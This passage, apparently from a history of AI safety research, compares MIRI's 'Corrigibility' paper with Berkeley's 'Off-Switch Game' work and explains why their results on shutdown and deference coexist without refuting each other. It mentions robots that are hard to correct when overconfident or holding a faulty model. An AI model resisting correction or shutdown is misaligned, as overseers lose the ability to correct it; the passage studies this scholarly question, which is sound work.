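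People outside the two institutions took over much of the comparison, so the founders had less need to do it themselves. A University of Cambridge reading group set the off-switch paper and "Corrigibility" for the same session. Its notice, *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility*, mentions disagreement about whether inverse reinforcement learning can guarantee corrigibility in every case. Holtman, Thornley and Neth wrote from outside both groups, and Carey returned to the subject with Everitt after leaving MIRI. Nayebi (2026) restates the five conditions of 2015 as his definition of corrigibility, then applies them to a game from Berkeley.

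The groups also disagreed about how much designers could get right. In 2022 Russell was much more hopeful than Yudkowsky that people could write a good enough prior. The CHAI student took a middle position. He or she thought that learning values is more robust than writing them down but still leaves a very thin margin of error, and that an off switch matters most when somebody has got the prior or the learning rule wrong. This is probably the deepest disagreement between the traditions, but it does not explain very well why they so seldom answered each other, since people who disagree about something so important usually have a reason to argue about it.

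The two groups may have found it easy not to answer each other because no published result refuted another. The 2015 proofs concern a button press that carries no information about the goal, the deference theorems concern a robot with a correct model, and Carey's examples concern a robot with a faulty one, so all of these results can be true together. Mathematicians must withdraw or repair a theorem that has a counterexample, but they can agree that its assumptions are unrealistic and carry on. "The Off-Switch Game" had already warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, so Russell's group could regard Carey's examples as an extension of its own work. MIRI could regard the deference theorems as correct and still think that they did not help solve its problem.
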